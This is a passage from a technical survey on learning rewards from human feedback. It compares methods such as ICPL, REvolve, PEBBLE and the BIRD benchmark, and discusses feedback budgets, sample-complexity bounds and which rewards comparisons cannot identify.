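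One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. The researchers trained the second player to respond as different simulated users would want, such as by rejecting any share below 30%. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and a conventional classifier did about equally well. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the classifier, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by an average of 32%. But GPT-3 gives only a yes or no for each attempt, which is a sparse reward, and a designer can't read it or change one part of it.

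In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward as a program. GPT-4 received a sentence describing the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. It wrote 16 programs, a standard algorithm trained a policy on each, and the best program went back to GPT-4 with a record of how each term of the reward had changed during training. After five rounds, GPT-4's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings to suit the experts' rewards.

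Eureka needs a numerical score to pick the best program, but a designer who can already score what the user wants has little reason to ask the user. Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka without a score, using a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. A large majority of 20 other people preferred the resulting gait to the one from the original Eureka reward, although the new gait was a little slower. Text2Reward, a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues, also revises reward code using a person's comments on videos, but it writes only one program per round.

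### Six programs and two picks

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the score and the comments with the user's choices between videos. These choices go into the language model's prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. The loop works as follows.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes six reward programs. It replaces any that fail to run.
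2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program, and the computer makes a video of each policy.
3. The user picks the best video and the worst.
4. The code behind both videos goes into the prompt, with the values that each term took during training. The prompt also describes how the winning programs have changed from round to round, and tells the model to build on the better program.
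5. The model writes six new programs and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, the user picks the best of the five winners.

The researchers converted the picks into pairwise comparisons to compare this method with ordinary preference learning. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

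This count is fair to the older methods and may even favor them. A user who reused earlier comparisons could find the best and worst of six with seven comparisons instead of nine. The picks also carry less information than 49 separate answers could. Each round has 30 possible combinations of best and worst, or at most 4.9 bits, so the whole session provides at most about 27 bits.

In one run with simulated choices, the model used this information to revise a reward for making a humanoid run as fast as possible. In the first round, the best program gave half its weight to speed and a quarter each to staying near a target speed and to making small movements. Over the next three rounds, the weight on speed rose to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In the fifth, the model lowered it to 0.7 and added its only new term, for staying upright. Most of the changes were to weights and other constants. The best task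 score rose from 5.80 in the first round to 8.23 in the fifth.

### Scores with simulated and real users

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PEBBLE, which fits a neural reward model to pairwise comparisons and reuses old experience in training. They also tested a version of ICPL without feedback, in which the language model wrote 30 programs from the original prompt. The simulated user in ICPL picked videos by their true task score, which the language model never received.

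| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 simulated answers | No feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged running) | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand (turning an object) | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand (turning an object) | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target) | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

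Higher is better in every row. On all five tasks, scores were higher with real people's choices than with no feedback, but on Humanoid and Allegro Hand the difference was only about 1%. The researchers count three of the five as improvements.

People's mistakes account for some of the shortfall. In the first round of one humanoid run, the volunteer picked a policy that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94, because the two robots ran in slightly different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. The volunteer easily ruled out two other robots that mostly spun in place. The run still improved after the wrong choice, with later picks scoring between 6.07 and 6.98.

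The reward code from this run also contains a mistake that the videos didn't reveal. The language model had labelled three terms as penalties for high forces, extreme joint angles and large movements. Each term shrinks towards zero as the force, angle or movement grows, and the program subtracts it, so the robot lost slightly more reward for using little force than for using a lot. The mistake remained through all five rounds. It probably did little harm, because the three weights were only 0.01 to 0.02, but it shows that someone has to read the code for its readability to help catch mistakes.

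### Teaching a humanoid to jump

Another task, making a humanoid "jump like a real human", had no obvious score. The most common result was a leg-lift, in which the robot raised one leg, pushed off with the other, and lowered the first leg to stay in the air longer. This met the literal task because the robot left the ground.

In the first round, a volunteer passed over the leg-lift and picked a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, even though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before pushing off. The leg-lift would have won if the robots had been scored on height, but the researchers found that programs producing it improved little in later rounds.

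Twenty other volunteers then compared this jump with the best one from the no-feedback version, and 17 preferred this jump. If the two had been equally good, a vote this favourable to ICPL would occur about once in 800 times. The no-feedback version also had many chances to produce a good jump, since it generated 180 programs across five experiments. But every judge saw the same two videos, so the vote is strong evidence about those two jumps but only weak evidence about how often the method would work.

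The code captured little of what the volunteer wanted. The winning programs in the first five rounds all had the same four terms, for upward movement, sideways drift, contact forces and leg joints, and differed almost entirely in how sharply each term responded. None of the terms rewarded using both legs together. The volunteer apparently influenced the result by choosing among policies, so training again on the same code might bring back the leg-lift.

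### How much of the saving comes from feedback

The researchers say that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than earlier methods. PEBBLE with 1,500 answers, about 31 times as many as ICPL's 49, still scored lower on every task where the methods' scores differed. With 15,000 answers, about 306 times as many, it again scored lower than ICPL. These results don't show that the language model learns 30 times as much from each answer.

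A shortage of answers wasn't PEBBLE's main problem on several tasks. On Shadow Hand it scored 0.26 with 49 answers and 0.25 with 15,000, and on Ant it did better with 1,500 answers (9.36) than with 15,000 (8.54). One possible reason is that the researchers had the older methods compare whole trajectories instead of their usual short clips, because runs varied in length.

ICPL also starts with much more information than PEBBLE. Its language model sees which variables the simulator tracks and can guess from its training which ones matter for running, while PEBBLE has to learn this from the answers. The scores without feedback give a rough measure of this advantage. On Ant, writing 30 programs without feedback closed 23% of the gap between PEBBLE with 15,000 answers and ICPL with simulated choices. On the other four tasks in the table, it closed between 70% and 95% of the gap.

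Each reported score is also the highest from five experiments. Each ICPL experiment trains 30 policies and keeps the best, so ICPL's reported score is the best of 150 policies, while PEBBLE's is the best of five. The no-feedback version is a fairer comparison because it had as many attempts as ICPL. ICPL beat it by 2.7 points on Ant, where scores typically varied between experiments by about 1.7 points for ICPL and 2.3 without feedback. Feedback probably helped on Ant, but five experiments are too few to tell by how much.

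A user who wants a robot to run needn't care whether the saving comes from feedback or from prior knowledge, but the difference matters more to a user with an unusual wish, such as keeping the cup away from one particular bowl. Nothing prompts the language model to include that wish in its first six programs, and if none of the videos shows the cup avoiding that bowl, the user can't pick that behavior. Yu and colleagues observed that performance depended on how varied the first programs were.

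Although users made few comparisons, each experiment with a real person took two to three days, because users waited several hours between rounds while the policies trained. Only seven volunteers taught the robots, five on the standard tasks and two on the jump, and all were students aged 19 to 30. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying. They suggest letting users explain their choices, and training one policy continuously as the reward changes so that users wait less.

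### Ratings from a crowd

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) also replaced Eureka's score with people's choices, but kept many reward programs at once. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 wrote 16 new programs, either by changing one term of an existing program or by combining terms from two. REvolve kept a new program if its rating was at least the average of its group, so a program with one good idea could survive without being the best overall.

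The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which has the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model. Every program starts at 1,500 points, and the winner of a comparison gains 32 times its predicted probability of losing. Between programs with equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A program rated 1,600 gains about 12 points if it beats one rated 1,500 and loses about 20 if it doesn't. In each generation, ten people judged 20 pairs of videos each, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. They also ticked boxes for what was good or needed work, and these comments went into the prompt.

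A new group of people then compared the best policies. In simulated driving, a human driver scored 1,586, REvolve 1,575, Eureka with human feedback 1,499 and an expert-written reward 1,397. The 11-point gap between the human and REvolve means that people would prefer the human's driving about 52% of the time. However, when the researchers trained new policies on the same reward in heavier traffic, the policies lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all of them. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause. The researchers ran each search only twice because training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 processors.

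### Letting a model watch most of the videos

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reduced the human work by having a vision-language model compare the candidates. The task was to win races in the game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and a filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier preferences. After training, the vision-language model compared every pair of drivers using video and driving data. A person watched only the winner and commented on it in words.

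The researchers repeated the whole search ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained on a reward that experts had refined by hand. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers. All ten searches with human comments produced a valid driver, and three of those drivers finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten searches produced a valid driver. A version like Text2Reward, with one reward per round and human comments, succeeded in eight of ten. The difference between ten and eight could easily be due to chance, but the difference between ten and three probably isn't.

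The human comments mattered even though the person saw only one driver per round. One of the researchers wrote them all, so they may have been better than an ordinary player's. The vision-language model agreed with people on 74% of pairs, but on only 63% when it had video alone. People agreed with one another on 79%. The filter probably contributed little, because it became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences, and no search collected more than 40.

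### Comparing the methods on equal terms

These studies used different tasks, language models and amounts of training, so their scores can't show which method is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare such methods. The paper implemented 14 published methods in one program, so that methods that make the same design choice run the same code. It then compared six of them on 21 simulated control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Each method trained 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained four.

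REvolve did best overall, but on humanoid tasks it did worse than RDA, a method that has a vision-language model judge the videos. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. These results are weak evidence about learning from a user, because REvolve ranked its programs here by benchmark performance instead of by people's choices, and the 14 methods did not include ICPL.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

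- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by how often the policy completed the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

If none of the 30 had any effect, about one would still be expected to look helpful by chance at the usual statistical threshold, so one of these four may not hold up. Many of the choices that failed to help were the researchers' own ideas. But they did find a good combination by trying 24 configurations, starting from RDA. It added five simple choices to RDA, and it beat RDA and every method that used benchmark performance except REvolve. A version that ranked its candidates by benchmark performance also beat REvolve.

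BIRD also tested whether multiple rounds of feedback help, by comparing 16 programs written all at once with 16 spread over several rounds. The number of rounds made no difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. This fits the ICPL results, where the first drafts were often good enough and feedback mattered most on a few tasks.

Later rounds mostly changed the weights, much as in the humanoid example. They didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written ones, and on the robot-arm tasks the average distance from those rewards rose slightly for every method tested, even as the policies improved. So a user's choices may lead to a good policy without producing a reward that resembles the one they had in mind.

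### What a viewer can and can't judge

Two of BIRD's researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored whether the policy had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning the way they would expect. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Both people rated only 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so the gap could be chance. A real gap is plausible, though, because people can reasonably disagree about how a robot arm should move more than about whether a drawer is open.

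They gave the humanoids' walking and crawling the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73. Even the nine policies that scored well on the hand-written reward looked unnatural. A user choosing between such videos would see the problem, but if every candidate flails, choosing the best one doesn't tell the language model what a normal walk looks like. The volunteer who taught the humanoid to jump was lucky that one of the first six robots tried to use both legs.

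Other failures are hard to see on video, such as the force of more than 3,000 newtons from the scratching robot described earlier. For such assistive tasks, people's completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's measurements at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks. People tended to rate the assistive robots too highly because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target or how hard it was pressing.

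A vision-language model has similar trouble. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5's ratings were furthest from the benchmark scores for the best policies, the ones a search most needs to tell apart. BIRD recommends giving such judges the measurements that matter for the task. The Gran Turismo results support this, since the model agreed with people more often when it had driving data as well as video. Measurements could also help a human user. Someone choosing between videos of the coffee arm can see the tilt of the cup, but would need a number on the screen to know how hard the gripper is squeezing it.

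## How much feedback is needed

The experiments described so far used between 49 comparisons (ICPL) and several million simulated answers. Much of this difference comes from how much information each program started with. But a few limits apply to every method, and a designer can use them to make a first estimate of how many questions to plan for.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

A yes/no answer has two possible values, so n answers have at most 2ⁿ possible combinations. If there are more candidate rewards than that, at least two fit the same answers, and the program can't tell them apart. Distinguishing N candidates therefore takes at least log₂ N answers. Nine answers can distinguish at most 512 candidates, so 1,000 candidates need at least ten. The 242 coffee preferences in the *Masked IRL* simulation need at least eight.

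The minimum number of answers rises in proportion to the number of features. If each weight can take ten values, four features give 10,000 candidates and require at least 14 answers, while eight features give 100 million candidates and require at least 27. Greater precision adds fewer answers, since doubling the number of values adds only one per feature.

Real users will usually have to answer more questions than this. The minimum assumes that every question splits the remaining candidates in half and that every answer is correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, the minimum rises from ten answers to 19. On the other hand, many sets of weights lead to the same best run, so a designer may not need to identify the reward exactly. A program that already assigns most of the candidates a low probability also has fewer left to rule out.

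### How the error shrinks

The floor doesn't tell a designer how accurate the reward will be after a given number of answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound on the error for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, assuming that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the questions between them vary every feature independently, the bound is

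E ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

- E is the typical error in the learned reward differences, measured over the pairs that the person compared. (It is the root mean square of those errors.)
- n is the number of answers.
- d is the number of features.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- γ is 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L caps the size of the features and B caps the size of the weights. This is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of LB.
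- C is a constant that doesn't depend on the other quantities.

Halving the error takes four times as many answers, because n is under a square root. More features also require more answers. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so going from four features to eight raises d + ln(1/δ) from about 7 to about 11, and the same guarantee takes about 1.6 times as many answers. The slope γ falls from 0.25 when LB is 0 to 0.018 when LB is 4, so the guarantee weakens when rewards can differ widely and many choices are therefore predictable.

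Language models use many more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the final layer of LLaMA 7B, an older open model. Going from four features to 4,096 would take nearly 600 times as many answers for the same bound. Zhu and colleagues point out that the features of meaningful prompts and replies usually occupy a much smaller space, so the real increase may be far less. The bound also applies only when the features are fixed, while engineers usually train the whole network.

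The guarantee covers only the kinds of pair that the person compared. If both coffee runs in every pair pass the person at the same distance, the learner can't infer the weight on that distance from any number of answers. If the distances differ only slightly, learning is possible but slow. With a single feature, if the typical difference between the two runs is a tenth as large, the bound on lost reward is ten times as large, and it takes 100 times as many answers to compensate. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the earlier questions covered least.

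More answers may not help if the robot relies too heavily on its estimate of the reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which a policy that maximises the learned reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many answers it gets. An option that rarely appears in the comparisons can look best because of one lucky answer. They instead plan cautiously, as in inverse reward design, over all the weights reasonably consistent with the answers. With n answers, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and they proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also see this as a reason to penalise a language model for drifting far from where it started.

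The bound doesn't give a value for C, so a designer can use it to work out how the amount of feedback should grow, but has to look at experiments to decide how much to start with.

### Getting more from each answer

An untrained robot mostly falls over, so the program learns little about what the person wants from a comparison of two clips. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had the robot practise before anyone compared clips. They rewarded it for reaching states far from those it had already visited, so the first clips showed more varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for everything the robot has done so far and keeps learning from all of it.

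On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward after 1,400 answers from a perfect simulated teacher. An updated version of the 2017 method didn't match its own results with the true reward, even after 2,100 answers. When Lee and colleagues added PEBBLE's two parts one at a time on a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly, and the practice phase improved it further.

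The researchers also answered questions themselves. One simulated robot had learned to walk on one leg because that earned the maximum score under its benchmark's hand-written reward. They taught it to use both legs with 200 answers.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two ways of producing training data without more human feedback. The first is *pseudo-labelling*. The reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer in a pair that nobody has judged. If it is at least 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task, the program trains on the prediction as though a person had given it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% confidence means a difference of 4.6 points between the clips' predicted total rewards. The second is cropping, in which the program trains on a random stretch of each clip, both of the same length, and keeps the person's original answer.

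With a few hundred simulated answers, adding pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE raised success on a difficult robot-arm task from about 50% to about 100%. But a pseudo-label contains no new information about the user. It makes the reward model more consistent with its existing predictions, so if the user misunderstood the task, pseudo-labels will probably reinforce the mistake. Cropping can also go wrong. If someone rejected a coffee run because of a spill in the last half-second, a crop that leaves out the spill has the wrong label. The simulated teacher judged clips by their total reward, so these experiments show little about either risk with real people.

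### Learning from related tasks

PEBBLE needed tens of thousands of answers for some robot-arm tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reduced PEBBLE's feedback budgets by a factor of 20 by training the reward model on other tasks first. It used meta-learning, which searches for starting parameters that a few small training steps can adapt to any of the earlier tasks. A model trained on opening drawers and windows can then adapt to opening doors with relatively few new answers. Each time new answers arrive, the program returns to those starting parameters and refits the model to all the answers for the new task.

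With 200 to 2,500 simulated answers per task, this method solved almost all of six new tasks nearly every time. On three of the tasks, it did almost as well with half the answers. Hejna and Sadigh left out PEBBLE's practice phase because it didn't help much with robot arms, which have to reach an object and handle it before anything useful happens.

This reduction in feedback depends on training beforehand with 1.5 million labelled pairs, 6,000 for each of 250 variations of the earlier tasks. A program labelled the pairs using known rewards. People would have needed between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to do this, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. The method therefore suits a designer who already has rewards or working policies for similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better when the new task is very different.

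In a further test with real users, one expert gave between 36 and 100 answers per policy on four tasks. With 64 answers per policy, the method did better at closing a window than PEBBLE, which failed completely. On the two robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the pretrained model, probably because it led the robot to interact with objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart. But pretraining seems to have held the robot back when closing a door. PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained model favoured grasping the handle first.

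In another test, four users gave 48 answers per policy to teach a simulated arm to reach a target. The pretrained model did better than PEBBLE for all four, but its results declined when a user agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. At that accuracy, 48 answers provide at most 9 bits, which isn't enough to distinguish 1,000 equally likely candidates. All four users knew about robot learning, so untrained users might fall below 75% more often.

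### Comparing groups of behaviours

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare groups of clips instead of pairs. The interface clusters similar behaviours. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then draws pairs made of one clip from each group. For groups of eight and five clips, it draws only eight of the 40 possible pairs, because training on all 40 often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

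Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, teaching a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. Policies trained on the group preferences earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and some said it took more mental effort.

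The extra preferences aren't independent evidence. When a user says that a group of eight beats a group of five, the program records eight preferences, but the user made only one choice. Any further information has to come from how the user selected and edited the groups. A simulation that gave each method the same number of preferences supports this. Groups chosen by the program led to significantly worse policies than pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated user did better than pairs, but the difference wasn't significant, and the simulated user knew the true reward of every clip.

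There are 24 ways to rank four replies, so a ranking can provide up to 4.6 bits, but sorting four replies takes up to five pairwise judgements. Asking for rankings therefore mainly reduces the number of questions, rather than the number of judgements the person makes. InstructGPT's training split each ranking into pairs, but Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting the ranking as a whole gives more precise estimates when there is a lot of data.

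### Combining kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop is a person interrupting the robot. As with reward-rational choice, every signal updates one shared belief about the reward, but each kind has its own formula for how likely a person is to give it. For stops, that probability rises as the robot's recent mistakes add up. The designer has to estimate how reliable each kind of signal is, but doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

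Baur and colleagues tested this on three small grid worlds, where a score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal. All four kinds of feedback together scored 100, 100 and 95, while comparisons alone scored 59, 80 and 78. However, the full mix contained 385 pieces and the comparisons only 64. When every version had 64 pieces, the full mix scored 62, 53 and 46, and comparisons alone scored 59, 70 and 75. Demonstrations with ratings did best on the first two grids, with 99 and 88. On three control tasks, the full mix stayed at or near the top.

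When the total amount of feedback is fixed, adding another kind can therefore waste some of it if it replaces a more informative kind. The best mix is also hard to know in advance. The researchers searched for it with 125 to 200 trials per combination, scored on the true reward, which a designer working with a real user couldn't do. They also counted a demonstration and a stop as one piece of feedback each, although a demonstration usually takes more effort. All the feedback was simulated.

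A mix offers some protection when one source is less reliable than expected. On the grids, the full mix with 385 pieces of feedback kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were much less reliable than the program assumed. With unreliable demonstrations, it kept between 38% and 77%.

### Measured budgets

Methods that learn from existing recordings can use small budgets too. *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses questions about a fixed dataset. It tries budgets of 10 to 100 answers, then tests the method with people on Atari games. The table compares this result with the others. A dash means the teacher was a program or the time is unknown.

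| Study | Task | Teacher | Answers | Human time | Prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | The researchers | 900 | Under 1 hour | None | Learned |
| Lee and colleagues | Backflip | The researchers | 50 | At most 1 hour | None | Learned |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Double backflip | The researchers | 1,032 preferences from groups | 34 minutes | None | Learned |
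| Lee and colleagues | Walking and running | Simulated | 1,400 | – | None | Matched training on the true reward |
| Park and colleagues | Robot-arm task | Simulated | A few hundred | – | None | About 100% success |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six robot-arm tasks | Simulated | 200 to 2,500 | – | 1.5 million labels from ten other tasks | Near 100% success on almost all |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Closing a window | One expert | 64 | About 45 minutes for four policies | The same | Better than PEBBLE, which failed |
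| Baur and colleagues | Three grid worlds | Simulated | 385 of four kinds | – | None | 95 to 100 out of 100 |
| *OPRIDE* | Atari games | 15 experienced players | 50 each per game | – | Recorded play | Better than other methods |
| Merker and colleagues | Carrying coffee | 12 people | 10 | – | List of features, demonstrations | Learned reward improved |
| Yu and colleagues (ICPL) | Five robot tasks | Five volunteers | Equivalent of 49 | 2 to 3 days, mostly waiting | Language model, simulator code | Better than without feedback |

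Ranking these rows by number of answers would be misleading, as the three backflips show. They used 900, 50 and 1,032 answers, but the largest number was for a double backflip and took only 34 minutes, because each decision produced several preferences. The people who designed each method also did the teaching. The result in each case was a video that looked right, so there is no common score.

Prior knowledge varies even more. Ten answers were useful in the coffee task because the program already had a list of features and had learned most of them from demonstrations. *UBP2* (2026) describes other methods that start with a reward model from similar tasks, recorded data about how the environment behaves, or human demonstrations with a pretrained model of the environment. *UBP2* itself starts with none of these, so if it needed more answers than those methods, that wouldn't mean it learned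 less from each one.

Studies also differ in what they count as an answer. Hejna and Sadigh count skipped questions towards the budget, Baur and colleagues count stops, and Kompatscher and colleagues count preferences that the user never gave individually.

### What the count leaves out

People can judge a short robot clip in a few seconds, but text takes longer. Two 300-word replies take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so 700 such comparisons would take about 29 hours, not counting time to think or check facts.

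Users also have to wait while the program retrains. In the study by Kompatscher and colleagues, retraining took about two minutes after every three minutes of feedback, so participants spent roughly 40% of each session waiting. Hejna and Sadigh's expert avoided some of this waiting by training four policies at the same time, which is why the 45 minutes in the table covers 256 answers. Hejna and Sadigh couldn't separate the time spent answering from the time spent training.

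Fatigue is hard to see in these studies because researchers design them to avoid it. *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for generating more informative comparisons, had 25 participants answer six questions per task and limited the number of methods compared so that participants wouldn't get tired. Error rates from such short sessions may underestimate those of someone answering hundreds of questions.

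Asking the user for fewer answers can also require more computing. A single run of MAVRL takes 2 to 15 minutes on one machine, but the final experiments used about 270,000 hours of processor time because they covered so many combinations. A designer who searches for the best mix of feedback will also need some of that extra computing time.

Feedback budgets estimated in simulation are usually too low for real people, as the 2017 experiments suggest. The gap may be wider for methods that choose questions by disagreement between reward models, since these tend to select closely matched pairs of clips. Hejna and Sadigh found that the clips in these pairs often looked identical to people, so they added a skip button and chose more questions at random.

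### Setting a budget

Neither the theory nor the table shows how much feedback a new task will need, so a designer has to measure how quickly the learned reward improves with the particular user and questions. The numbers in the following procedure are invented.

1. **Run a pilot.** Ask about 50 questions under normal conditions and record the total time, including waiting. Repeat some of the questions later in the session. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, a user who gives the same answer 82% of the time is right about 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 90% of the user's answers.

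2. **Hold some answers back.** Choose these test questions at random and never train on the answers. Questions picked by an active-learning rule are often unusually hard, so they would make the model look worse than it is. The test set also has to be large enough. If the true agreement is 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 test answers and 2.8 with 200. When answers are scarce, the designer can divide them into several parts and hold back each part in turn.

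3. **Plot agreement against the number of answers.** Train the reward model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 answers, and measure how often it predicts the held-out ones. Doubling the budget at each step makes the plot easier to read, because under the bound above each doubling reduces the error by about 30%. Some slowing is therefore normal.

4. **Decide what a flat curve means.** Suppose agreement goes from 64% to 72%, 78% and 79%. The last 100 answers added almost nothing, but the model is still 11 points below the 90% ceiling. More questions of the same kind probably won't help. The program may lack a feature, or the pairs may hardly vary in something the user cares about. The designer could ask the user for reasons, invite a correction, or show runs that differ more. If the curve had flattened at 88%, it would be reasonable to stop.

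5. **Repeat the test when the behaviour changes.** As the policy improves, the designer should add new test questions from its current runs. If agreement is high on the old clips but low on the new ones, the remaining budget should go to the new ones.

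## Checking whether the reward matches what the user meant

A reward model that predicts held-out answers well has learned most of what it can from such answers. It may still be wrong, because different rewards can predict the same answers and the user may have misunderstood what they were judging.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. The wrong constant can make an agent cut a task short as well as prolong it. Suppose the coffee arm can take a direct route of 10 steps at −2 points per step or a detour of 14 steps at −1. It can also take the detour and then circle above the table until step 100, still at −1 per step.

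| Run | True total | Total with 2 added to each step | Total with 2 subtracted from each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct run | −20 | 0 | −40 |
| Detour | −14 | 14 | −42 |
| Detour, then circling | −100 | 100 | −300 |

Under the true reward, five-step clips of the direct run and the detour total −10 and −5. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes the totals 0 and 5, and subtracting 2 makes them −20 and −15. The difference is always 5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers under all three rewards. But the best run is the detour under the true reward, circling when 2 is added, and the direct run when 2 is subtracted.

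Comparing whole runs of different lengths helps, because a user who prefers the detour to the circling run gives evidence against the second reward. Another remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task with steps that always earn zero. Adding a constant c then changes a clip with three real steps by 3c and one with five by 5c, so the answers depend on c. Knox and colleagues found that, in grid worlds where the task's length varied, the partial-return model performed catastrophically without this remedy, with both simulated and human answers. Even with it, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains if people judge by regret.

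A designer can check for this bias before training a policy by looking for loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If a loop's total reward is positive and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever. In small simulated grids, the sign of the best loop's total reward, together with whether the task should end, predicted whether the bias would help or harm the agent in 73 of the 75 runs where the bias made a difference.

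In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If people compare clips of every length, including empty ones, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur, because each step can be compared with an empty clip, which earns zero.

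If people compare only whole runs from the start, their comparisons can't determine two parts of the reward. One is the reward for steps the agent can never reach. The other is any *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, for example, the arm might gain 5 points for approaching the table and lose 5 for leaving it. These additions cancel over a whole run, except for the starting state's number. If that number is the same for every possible start, the total reward of every run changes by the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so it does no harm here.

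The reward for unreachable steps can cause problems when the setting changes. If the arm could never reach the stove while the user was teaching it, the user's answers don't constrain the reward for touching the stove, and the stove may be within reach in another kitchen.

Demonstrations leave more rewards possible than comparisons do, because they depend only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose a robot slips on half its steps across a wet floor. A reward of 4 for staying upright and −4 for slipping averages zero, as does a reward of −1 for staying upright and 1 for slipping. If the chance of slipping falls to 10%, the first average becomes 3.2 and the second −0.8. The original demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards, but comparing a clip of a slip with a clip of a safe step can.

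With language models, comparisons of single replies don't show how much later turns should count. Suppose an immediate answer earns 3 points, while a clarifying question earns 1 point now and leads to 4 points on the next turn. The answer is better if later turns don't count, but the question is better, at 4.6 points, if the next turn counts for 90% as much as the current one. Under the partial-return model, people would choose between the two replies the same way in both cases. *Learning Optimal Advantage* points out that the developers of ChatGPT and other early assistants gave later turns no weight, without explaining why.

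### Good predictions from the wrong cue

Suppose a plant stands on the far side of the table from the laptop, so the cup passes near the plant in every good run. A reward for closeness to the plant may then predict the user's choices just as well as a reward for distance from the laptop. If the arm has learned the plant reward and someone moves the plant next to the laptop, the arm will carry the coffee there.

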